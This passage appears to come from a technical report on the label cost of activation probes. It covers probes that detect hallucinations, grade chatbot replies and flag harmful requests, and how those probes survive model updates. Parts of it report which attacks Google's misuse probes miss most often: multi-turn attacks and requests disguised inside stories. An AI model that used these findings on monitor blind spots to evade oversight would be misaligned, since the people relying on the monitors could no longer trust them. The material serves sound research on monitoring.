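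The table gives the AUROC of probes on Llama-3.3-70B. The LoRA probe also trains small matrices added to the model's layers, which improves detection but can change what the model writes.

| Test set | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench, medical answers | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
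| TriviaQA, short answers | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH, worked solutions | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The probes did as well on HealthBench as on LongFact, although no HealthBench prompts were in the training data. That is encouraging for a clinic, but the training prompts did include medical topics, and Claude labelled both datasets. These probes detect invented details, so they could miss a wrong recommendation that contains only real drugs and doses.

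Short trivia answers are cheaper to label, but probes trained only on them stayed about 0.10 AUROC behind probes trained on long answers when tested on long answers, however many trivia examples they had. When tested on trivia, probes trained on long answers were less than 0.05 behind probes trained on trivia.

The expensive labels could serve several models, however. When a LoRA probe trained on one model's answers was tested on another model's, its score usually changed by no more than 0.02 to 0.04. All the probes did worse on answers from larger models, perhaps because a small model can't recognise facts it hasn't learned. Small training sets also worked nearly as well as large ones. On LongFact, LoRA probes scored 0.87 to 0.89 for the three models with 2,000 labelled answers each, compared with 0.89 and 0.90 for the two models whose probes trained on about 25,000 examples. The models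 differ, so this is only rough evidence that $1,400 of labelling buys most of the performance.

### The cost of wrong labels

If a share r of evenly split labels is wrong at random, n labels are worth about

n(1 − 2r)²

correct ones for fitting a mean-difference probe. Claude disagreed with a human on 16% of phrases. If all of those were random mistakes by Claude, each label would be worth 0.46 of a correct one, and the effective price would rise from $0.70 to about $1.50. That would still be cheap.

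Wrong labels in the test set cause a different problem. With evenly split classes and random mistakes,

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − 2r)(true AUROC − 0.5)

At r = 0.16, a perfect probe would score only 0.84. The LoRA probes scored 0.89 to 0.91 on long answers, so Claude's mistakes can't be both that common and entirely random. Claude may be more accurate than a check of 50 phrases suggests, or the probes may have learned some of its consistent mistakes, such as treating true but obscure facts as unsupported. Relabelling 224 test answers with Claude Opus 4 changed the AUROC by only about 0.01, but two Claude models may well make the same mistakes.

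Wrong validation labels make it harder to choose between candidate probes. At r = 0.16, a true gap of 0.05 AUROC looks like 0.034, and consistent mistakes can put the worse candidate ahead. When Kantamneni and colleagues flipped up to half of the training labels, they stopped using validation scores to choose a method, because a developer with bad training labels would have bad validation labels too.

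A probe can help find bad labels. CoLA is a widely used set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that many sentences that were labelled grammatical but that their probes classified as ungrammatical did look ungrammatical. They had three LLMs judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority vote disagreed with 25% of the labels. An earlier check by native speakers had found 13% disagreement, so the LLMs may have been wrong about some sentences. A clinic could still use the same method to decide which labels a second physician should review.

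### Letting a probe label the rest

In label propagation, a probe trained on a few labels assigns labels to a much larger set. The examples are real, unlike those in synthetic data, and only the labels are artificial. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) tested this on preference data, where each example is a pair of responses and the label indicates which one people prefer. They trained a linear probe on 500 labelled pairs, using activations from three layers just past the middle of the model. The probe then scored both responses in each of up to 50,000 unlabelled pairs and marked the higher-scoring one as preferred.

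They compared the probe with asking the same model which response was better, and with fine-tuning the model as a classifier on the same 500 pairs. They tried fine-tuning on one model. The table shows how often each method's labels matched the original ones.

| Model and method | HH-RLHF | Nectar | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B, asked | 49.6% | 49.8% | 50.2% |
| Qwen 3 0.6B, fine-tuned classifier | 56.5% | 85.5% | 57.2% |
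| Qwen 3 0.6B, probe | 57.7% | 75.3% | 62.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B, asked | 51.2% | 85.0% | 63.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B, probe | 58.2% | 77.7% | 62.6% |
| Qwen 3 14B, asked | 47.2% | 89.9% | 71.2% |

Asking the smallest model was no better than guessing, while a probe on the same model found a clear signal. Neither the probe nor the fine-tuned classifier was consistently better. On Nectar and UltraFeedback, asking Qwen 3 14B gave more accurate labels than any of the probes and used no human labels. The probe did better on HH-RLHF, where asking even the largest model was no better than chance.

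Galatolo and Beloucif underestimate the accuracy ceiling on HH-RLHF. They argue that about 60% is close to the ceiling because human annotators agree with each other only about 63% of the time. But if each annotator independently picks the better response with probability q, two annotators agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which equals 0.63 when q is about 0.75. A probe that always picked the better response would therefore match a single annotator's label about 75% of the time.

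The researchers then used the propagated labels to train language models with DPO, a method that makes a model more likely to write the preferred response and less likely to write the other one. An LLM judge compared the results with those of models trained directly on original labels. When both methods started from 500 original labels, propagation gave better results for four of five models, though one of those margins was only 38.0% to 37.6%. Propagation from 500 labels was still better for four of five models when direct training used 1,000 labels, but worse for all five when it used 2,500. For most of the models, propagating 500 labels therefore worked as well as training directly on somewhere between two and five times as many.

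The formula for random label errors gives a similar answer. At 60% accuracy, 50,000 labels are equivalent to 2,000 correct ones (50,000 × 0.2²). The match may be partly luck, because a probe's mistakes aren't random and DPO isn't a mean-difference probe.

The paper also claims that its method can compete with training on 50 to 100 times as many labels. The strongest support comes from IPO, a variant of DPO intended to reduce overfitting. On HH-RLHF, human raters preferred Llama 3.2 3B trained with IPO on propagated labels to the same model trained on 50,000 original labels, by 76% to 19%. But on Nectar and UltraFeedback, the propagated labels lost to random labels in all ten comparisons that used IPO. When random labels give better results than informative ones, a win over the original labels is weak evidence that the propagated labels are good. With DPO, 50,000 original labels beat the propagated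 labels for every model on all three datasets.

### How a probe reinforces its mistakes

Galatolo and Beloucif warn that any bias in the first few hundred labels spreads to all the labels propagated from them. On Nectar, the probe's errors tended to involve pairs of responses that differed in length. If a probe favours long responses, a model trained on its labels learns to write them. Discarding the pairs the probe was least confident about barely improved the labels, because a probe can be confident when it relies on a shortcut.

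A clinic would gain little from training a second logistic regression probe on propagated labels. The first probe's weights already separate the labels it assigned, so the second probe mostly learns to copy those weights.

The clinic can improve a mean-difference probe by using it to label new replies, then fitting a second mean-difference probe to those labels. In the Gaussian example, the first probe, with 5,000 dimensions and 100 labels, was 71% accurate. With an unlimited number of new replies, the second would be 95% accurate. The first probe's sampling errors partly average out over the new replies, while the difference between correct and erroneous replies remains.

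That gain depends on correctness being the only thing that divides the replies. Suppose that length divides them just as strongly and is unrelated to correctness. A probe fitted to a small, unlucky sample agrees with correctness on 60% of replies and with length on 70%. After one round of relabelling, the new probe agrees with length on 88% of replies but with correctness on only 61%. The propagated labels wouldn't reveal that the new probe mainly detects length, so the clinic would still need physicians' labels to test it.

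### Choosing which replies to label

Active learning is a way to choose the examples whose labels are likely to help most. The developer labels a small initial set, fits a classifier, uses it to choose the next batch to label, and repeats. In uncertainty sampling, the developer picks the examples whose predicted classes are least certain. Margin sampling does this by choosing examples with the smallest gap between the two most probable classes, and entropy sampling by choosing those with the most evenly spread probabilities. For a probe with two classes, both methods choose the examples with a probability closest to 0.5. In diversity sampling, the developer picks examples that differ from one another, so that the labels cover more of the material.

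In *No Free Lunch in Active Learning*, Rauch, Wirth and colleagues (2025) compared seven strategies on ten text classification tasks. Their classifier was logistic regression on vectors from a frozen model, which is close to a linear probe. The vectors came from five of the best text-embedding models, which represent a whole text as one vector, and from two smaller baselines. Each experiment ran for 20 rounds after the initial set, with 500 to 5,000 labels in total.

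TypiClust, which groups similar texts and picks typical examples from different groups, was most often the best method for choosing the initial set, up to about 250 to 300 labels. Its advantage was large on a task with 77 kinds of banking question but marginal on one with two classes, even with 50 labels. CoreSet, which is designed to spread its choices evenly through the space of vectors, did worse than picking at random.

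In later rounds, no strategy was best everywhere. Margin sampling did very well on some datasets, while entropy sampling and BADGE, which combines uncertainty with diversity, were more consistent. They often gained more when the vectors came from a better embedding model, probably because uncertainty is useful only when it reflects a hard example. If the vectors are poor, the classifier may be uncertain about a reply only because the vector leaves out the information needed to classify it.

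Rauch and colleagues didn't test probes on the activations of a model that generates text, so their results support active learning for a clinic only by analogy. The clinic's two-class task also resembles the one where choosing the initial examples carefully helped least. The clinic would have to try several strategies to find out which suits its replies, and that would use up the labels it wanted to save.

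Labels chosen this way also aren't a random sample, so physicians would have to label one separately to estimate the chatbot's error rate.

### Asking the question before probing

A probe usually reads a model's activations while the model processes a text without being asked anything about it. *Prompted probing* adds a question after the text, such as "Does this reply contain a medical error?", and reads the activations at the end of the question. Those activations should already contain the information needed for the answer, so the probe has less to learn from labels.

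Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, tested this at OpenAI on a version of GPT-4o. They trained probes to detect harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions and the sentiment of film reviews. Probes did better with the question than without it, especially when there were few training examples. The advantage mostly held up when the researchers trained on English and tested on other languages, or switched between conversations and other text. Probes with the question matched or beat those without it in all four of these comparisons.

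Tillman and Mossing's baseline was to ask GPT-4o the question and compare its scores for "Yes" and "No". This needs no training labels and was hard to beat with little data. With enough examples, all the probes could beat it, by the widest margin on wrong factual answers. Putting 1 to 32 labelled examples in the prompt didn't improve GPT-4o's answers and tended to make them worse on harassment and violence. A developer with a few dozen labels may therefore do better to train a prompted probe on them than to add them to the prompt. But Tillman and Mossing made little effort to improve their prompts and didn't let the model reason before answering, so an LLM judge could do better than their baseline.

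A prompted probe needs fewer labels but more computation, because it always requires another pass over the text. If the question comes after the text, one pass over the text can be reused for many questions, and the model only has to process each short question separately. Putting the question both before and after the text helped slightly more, but the pass could then no longer be shared between questions.

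### Rewriting activations as features

A sparse autoencoder turns activations into a long list of features, most of which are zero. If a few of these features capture what the developer wants to detect, a probe trained on those few has far fewer weights to fit and may need far fewer labels. However, the developer must use labels to find the right features among thousands, and the autoencoder may not have a feature for the concept.

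Kantamneni and colleagues kept the 16 or 128 features whose averages differed most between the two classes, then fitted a logistic regression to them. To measure the benefit, they picked the best method for each dataset by validation score, once with these probes among the candidates and once without. Adding the probes gave no average gain when there were few training examples or when one class's share of the data ranged from 5% to 95%. The probes also did no better than ordinary logistic regression when some training labels were wrong.

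The features could be narrower than they looked. One identified the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but scored only 0.64 after the researchers translated the sentences into French. But on the CoLA sentences that appeared to be mislabelled, the best single feature was right more often than ordinary logistic regression, possibly because a probe with one input is less able to fit labelling errors.

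Tillman and Mossing had more success with sparse autoencoders. Their best version, which took each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, outperformed an ordinary probe on the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues found that taking the highest value raised the share of datasets on which autoencoder probes beat ordinary ones from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when they let the ordinary probes use the whole text too, through the attention design described earlier. Tillman and Mossing didn't include an attention probe, so part of their gain may come from using more of the text.

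### Which labels each method saves

| Method | Labels for fitting | Labels for validation and testing |
|---|---|---|
| LLM with web search | Replaces most human labels | Humans still have to check the LLM |
| Label propagation | Two- to fivefold saving for most models in one experiment | No saving |
| Active learning | Saving varies with the task and the vectors | No saving, and needs a separate random sample |
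| Question before probing | Saves most when examples are few | No saving |
| Sparse autoencoder features | No average saving | No saving |

Combining these methods doesn't necessarily reduce the number of labels needed any further. Tillman and Mossing found that combining prompted probing with sparse autoencoders worked little better than using one of them alone.

Saving only on training labels also limits how much a clinic can cut its bill. About 300 of the 510 to 820 labels estimated earlier are for testing, so even a fivefold cut in training labels would leave a total of about 340 to 400. At least three quarters of those would be test labels. Reducing their number depends on methods such as prediction-powered inference, which saved the clinic in the earlier example only about a quarter of its labels.

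## Probes in production and after model updates

A clinic pays once for the labels that train a probe, but pays for every reply that an LLM judge grades. A probe therefore saves money only if it grades enough replies before a change in the model or the task makes it unreliable. Alibaba and Google DeepMind have described probes built for production traffic, and other researchers have tested what happens to a probe when the model changes.

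### Alibaba's satisfaction scores

*BoRP* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that Alibaba's Qwen unit developed to score users' satisfaction with whole conversations from 1 to 5. The researchers started with no written scoring standard and few examples of very good or very bad conversations, which are rare in ordinary traffic.

To find such examples without labels, they made a contrast pair from each conversation, with a positive and a negative ending, and subtracted the activations to get a vector v. The length of v tended to rise with satisfaction, and conversations at both extremes lay far from the average. The researchers combined these two patterns in one index:

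PI = z(‖v‖₂) × ‖v − c‖₁ / μ

Here z(‖v‖₂) is the length of v in standard deviations above or below the mean, c is the average vector, ‖v − c‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between the entries of v and c, and μ is the average of that sum over all conversations. An unusual conversation gets a high score if its vector is long and a very negative score if its vector is short.

Qwen3-Max, a larger model, compared conversations from the two ends of this index and drafted a scoring rubric. It merged three drafts into one, which staff could then adjust. The rubric gives 5 for strong praise, 4 for a logical follow-up question, 3 for a neutral reaction, 2 for corrections or repeated questions, and 1 for insults or outright rejection. Experts used it to rate 700 conversations and agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha above 0.90. Agreement was probably easier because the rubric describes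 reactions visible in the conversation. A clinic couldn't judge medical correctness from such reactions, since a patient may thank the chatbot for a wrong dose.

The researchers then fitted the probe by partial least squares, a form of regression that looks for directions in which the activations vary together with the score. The first direction is proportional to

Σ (yᵢ − ȳ) vᵢ

where yᵢ is the expert's score for conversation i and ȳ is the average score. With only two classes, this is the mean-difference direction. The probe uses five such directions, along with the length of v and its distance from the average. Because middling conversations dominated the data, the researchers also removed some typical conversations and repeated unusual ones. Without this resampling, alpha between the probe and the experts fell from 0.80 to 0.62. Replacing partial least squares with principal components,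 which ignore the scores, lowered it to 0.55.

| Method | Alpha with experts | Cost per 100,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Qwen3-14B | 0.80 | – |
| Probe on Qwen3-8B | 0.73 | $4 |
| Qwen3-Max, prompted | 0.73 | $124 |
| Qwen3-14B, prompted | 0.62 | $28 |
| M-Prometheus 14B, a fine-tuned judge | 0.49 | $34 |

The cheapest probe, at $4, only matched Qwen3-Max in agreement. The probe with the best agreement beat Qwen3-Max, but it reads a larger model, so it would cost more to run.

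The developers tested their own system, using five-fold cross-validation on the same 700 conversations. They compared it only with Alibaba's models and M-Prometheus, because company data could not leave the country. The prompted judges also wrote whole-number scores, which did worse than probability-weighted scores for some judges in Girrbach and colleagues' experiments.

Sun and colleagues also tested the method on HelpSteer2, a public set of chatbot responses with human ratings. They refitted the probe for each of four criteria, using 500 to 1,200 labels per criterion and 3,400 in total. The results show that the method can be refitted, but they do not show that one probe transfers between criteria. The probe reached a higher alpha than Qwen3-Max on correctness (0.50 versus 0.40), coherence (0.54 versus 0.39) and verbosity (0.70 versus 0.15), and a slightly lower one on complexity (0.75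 versus 0.76).

Part of the large gap on verbosity arose because Qwen3-Max's scores were too high. It still ranked the responses fairly well (its scores had a correlation of 0.62 with the human ratings), so a small labelled sample might have been enough to correct the scale. The same correction would do little for satisfaction scores, where Qwen3-Max's correlation (0.74) was almost the same as its alpha.

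### How many conversations pay for the labels

Suppose that each satisfaction label costs $5, less than the $8 assumed for a physician's. The 700 labels then cost $3,500. Compared with Qwen3-Max, the smaller probe saves $120 per 100,000 conversations, or $0.0012 each, so

break-even point = label cost / saving per conversation = 3,500 / 0.0012 ≈ 2.9 million conversations

Compared with prompted Qwen3-14B, the probe saves only $24 per 100,000 conversations, so it breaks even after 14.6 million. One GPU running the probe can score about 1.4 million conversations a day, according to Sun and colleagues' figures. A service with that much traffic would recover the cost of its labels in about two days against Qwen3-Max and eleven days against Qwen3-14B. A clinic with 1,000 conversations a day would need 8 years against Qwen3-Max and 40 years against Qwen3-14B.

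Some of these assumptions favour the judge. The $124 for Qwen3-Max matches the price of its input tokens alone. The 200 output tokens per conversation that the researchers assume would add $36 and lower the first break-even point to about 2.2 million conversations. A judge also needs expert labels for testing, as the comparison with LLM judges showed. If 300 of the 700 labels would be needed anyway, the probe has to recover only $2,000, which takes 1.7 million conversations against the $124 judge and 8.3 million against the $28 one. But the prices date from late 2025, and if the price of the $124 judge fell by half, the original break-even point would roughly double, to 6 million.

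The bill grows quickly when a company needs several probes. If each domain and each criterion requires its own labels,

label cost = domains × criteria × labels per probe × price per label

The table assumes 700 labels per probe at $5 each. It also assumes that the judge can grade every criterion in a single call, so extra criteria don't raise its price.

| Domains | Criteria | Labels | Label cost | Break-even, $124 judge | Break-even, $28 judge |
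|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 700 | $3,500 | 2.9 million | 14.6 million |
| 1 | 4 | 2,800 | $14,000 | 11.7 million | 58.3 million |
| 5 | 1 | 3,500 | $17,500 | 14.6 million | 72.9 million |
| 5 | 4 | 14,000 | $70,000 | 58.3 million | 291.7 million |

Extra criteria add little to the cost of running the probe. Alibaba's system processes each conversation once and reuses the result for every criterion, so each extra criterion only requires processing the short text that describes it. Labels for extra criteria may also cost less than $5 each, because an expert who has already read a conversation can rate it on four criteria in one sitting. If each criterion requires a separate call to the judge, the judge's cost also rises, and the probe breaks even at 14.6 million conversations instead of 58.3 million for five domains with four criteria.

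A second domain offers fewer savings, because the experts have to read new conversations. Whether a domain recovers the cost of its labels also depends on its own traffic. A company with one busy service and four quiet ones might recover that cost in a week for the busy one and never for the others. How much labelled data the domains can share depends on how well probes transfer between them, which varied widely between the concepts that Checkervarty tested.

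### Long prompts and Google's probes

Kramár and colleagues built their training set for Gemini 2.5 Flash from several sources. Cybersecurity experts selected and labelled short attack requests and similar harmless ones, such as a question about how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. Synthetic conversations provided longer exchanges, including some that became malicious only after several turns. Ordinary chat and coding traffic served as benign examples.

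Gemini also accepts prompts of about a million tokens, and probes trained on short prompts failed on prompts this long. To build long test prompts, the researchers placed short requests before, after or among the contents of code repositories. Each long prompt kept the label of its original request, so nobody had to read it to label it.

A probe that averages over tokens tends to miss a short attack in a very long input. If 200 of 900,000 tokens are malicious, they contribute only 1/4,500 of the average. An attention probe can give those tokens more weight, but hundreds of thousands of other tokens still dilute their contribution.

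The researchers' MultiMax design replaces the average with a maximum:

score = Σ over heads of maxⱼ (v · yⱼ)

Each head has its own scoring vector v, and yⱼ is the output of a small neural network applied to token j's activations. One suspicious token can now trigger the probe however long the prompt is, but each extra token is another chance for a false alarm. As a compromise, the design that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests takes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest average.

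| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long benign prompts | Multi-turn attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 35.5% |
| MultiMax probe | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% | 44.8% |
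| Ten-token window probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

Training the ordinary attention probe on long prompts worked about as well as the new designs, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts because the activations no longer fitted in the memory of Google's chips. The extra cost came from computation, since the in-domain labels were free. The window probe avoided this cost by training only on short prompts.

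Better designs didn't solve the other problems. The window probe still missed about twice as many multi-turn attacks as prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash did, even though all the probes had synthetic multi-turn conversations in their training data. It also missed about twice as many attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised by hiding the request inside a story. But it missed only 2.4% of a set of known jailbreaks, compared with 8.7% for Flash, although its training data contained none of them. A developer would have struggled to predict from a description of these test sets which ones the probe would handle badly. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation requires both a suitable design and varied training data.

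The Gemini probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as an LLM classifier because it reuses activations that Gemini has already computed while processing the user's prompt. Alibaba's probe needs a separate pass through a reader model, which limits the saving to about 7-fold against Qwen3-14B and 31-fold against Qwen3-Max.

The error rate was lowest when the probe handled clear cases and passed about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, though the error bars are wide. This arrangement still saves money. If Alibaba's smaller probe sent 8% of conversations to Qwen3-Max, the cost would rise from $4 to about $14 per 100,000 conversations, and the break-even point from 2.9 million to 3.2 million.

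### Probes on an updated model

A break-even calculation over millions of conversations holds only if the probe keeps working for that long. But companies often fine-tune their models or quantise them (store the weights with fewer bits to make the model cheaper to run), and either change can alter the activations that a probe reads.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested whether probes still work after a model is updated, using Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Duan trained linear probes on the original models to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and the unsafe requests in XSTest, a set in which safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words. Duan then updated the models and ran the unchanged probes on the same held-out texts. Repeating this with different layers and training samples gave 2,520 comparisons.

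| Update | Median change in AUROC | Probes that lost at least 0.05 | Probes that fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| The same LoRA changes, merged into the weights | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| LoRA on a quantised model | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

Quantisation is designed to keep a model's behaviour the same, and it seems to leave the activations nearly unchanged too. Fine-tuning is not constrained to preserve behaviour. The 2,520 comparisons provide less evidence than the same number of independent comparisons would, because the merged models are nearly copies of the unmerged ones and the fine-tuning results come from only four training recipes on two models.

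The losses also depended on the task. Across all updates, 57% of the probes for personal information lost at least 0.05, compared with 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for XSTest. Two of the seven fine-tuned versions of each model had been trained to remove personal information from text, which may have disturbed the features that the worst-affected probes used.

AUROC understates how much performance probes lose at a strict threshold. The median high-stakes probe lost only 0.014 AUROC, but its recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 12 percentage points. In a smaller check, probes applied to the model's responses lost 0.082 AUROC, compared with 0.030 for probes applied to the prompts, so probes used to grade answers may be affected more.

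The updated models' activations usually still contained the information that the probes had detected. When Duan retrained probes on these activations, the probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. This retraining could use the old labels because the texts had not changed.

He also repaired probes without using labels at all. He ran the same unlabelled prompts through the original and updated models and fitted a matrix A such that

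A h′(x) ≈ h(x)

where h(x) and h′(x) are the original and updated models' activations for prompt x. The old probe then reads A h′(x), which puts the new activations back into the form it learned from. In a test of 216 cases, 105 needed no repair, and this realignment repaired all the other 111. Duan's standard for a repair was lenient, since a probe passed if it regained half of its lost AUROC or rose above 0.70. But the actual recovery was much better than that. Probes for personal information returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 on the original models. When he deliberately mismatched the pairs of activations, the method failed, as it should.

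Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found almost no loss after much heavier training. He trained probes on four base models and applied them to each model's instruction-tuned version and to a version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 800,000 examples produced with its R1 reasoning model. The direction separating unsafe from safe prompts turned by 17 to 35 degrees, yet AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. In the earlier Gaussian example, a 35-degree turn would preserve 82% of the separation between the classes. The probes on the DeepSeek versions kept 88% to 98%, possibly because part of the turn was in directions that don't affect their scores.

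The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because XSTest was also the task on which Duan's probes held up best. Token position may also matter, since Tsatsos averaged activations over the last eight tokens of the prompt, while Duan used only the final token. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested probes for the authorship of texts before and after post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. Probes on the text itself changed little, but probes at the position where the model forms its answer transferred only partially. A probe that averages over a reply might therefore last longer than one that uses only the final token.

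Even if a probe's AUROC stays stable when the model changes, its false positive rate at a fixed threshold may not. At their default threshold, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming prompts from another dataset when applied to the base models, and 38% to 68% when applied to DeepSeek's versions.

### Moving a probe to an unrelated model

A matrix fitted to paired activations is one way to connect two versions of a model. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, propose another that also works between models of different sizes and from different companies. They choose 300 to 600 reference texts, called anchors, and describe each new text by the angles between its activations and those of the anchors:

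r(x) = [angle(g(x), g(a₁)), …, angle(g(x), g(aₖ))]

Here g(x) joins the activations from every layer into one vector, and a₁ to aₖ are the anchors. The description has k numbers whatever the size of the model, so a probe trained on one model's descriptions can take another model's descriptions as input. The new model only has to process the anchors once, without labels.

In two of their tests, the probe classified text that the new model had written. In predicting whether the new model's solutions to mathematics problems would be correct, a probe trained on other models' solutions had an average AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the new model's own labelled solutions. For unsafe replies on one dataset, the figures were 0.86 and 0.95. Old labels can therefore be used to train a fairly good probe even when both the activations and the outputs are new.

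But the method sometimes failed with no sign of it in the unlabelled data. On mathematics problems with GPT-OSS-20B, the borrowed probe scored 0.52, barely better than guessing, while a probe trained on that model's own labels scored nearly 0.79. Bakker and Louizos found that transfer was often weak for models that performed poorly on the task, but this failure doesn't obviously fit that pattern, because borrowed probes worked well on GPT-OSS-20B for trivia.

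### Old labels and new outputs

What matters most for reuse is whether the texts have changed or only the model that reads them.

| What changes | Labels for training | Labels for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Only the reader model | Reusable | Reusable |
| The deployed model, when the probe reads users' requests | Reusable | Reusable while the requests stay similar |
| The chatbot, when the probe grades its replies | Often reusable | New labels needed |
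| The standard for a correct answer | Reusable only where the verdict is the same | New labels needed where the verdict may differ |
| The topic or format | Partly reusable, depending on transfer | New labels needed |

In one example of the first case, from Alibaba's results, moving the probe from Qwen2.5-14B to Qwen3-14B raised its alpha from 0.69 to 0.80 with the same 700 labels. At the speed of the smaller probe, reprocessing 700 conversations takes less than a minute on one GPU.

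Google's probes belong to the second case because they classify prompts that users write. A malicious request remains malicious when Google updates Gemini, although Google still has to retrain the probe on the new activations. Google needs new labels when attackers change their methods.

The clinic grades replies, so the texts change whenever it replaces the chatbot. It can avoid the problem that Duan studied by keeping the same open reader model. The reader's activations for a given text then stay the same, so the clinic doesn't have to realign or retrain the probe because of changed activations. However, it has to run the reader over every reply as an extra pass. It also has to check that the probe detects the new chatbot's errors, which requires about 300 new test labels under the earlier assumptions, or $2,400 at $8 each.

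If the clinic switched models once a year, test labels would cost $2,400 a year. Switching every two months to keep up with new releases would raise that to $14,400. Relabelling the training data each time as well would bring the annual total to between about $24,500 and $39,400, based on the earlier estimate of 510 to 820 labels. An LLM judge would need the same tests.
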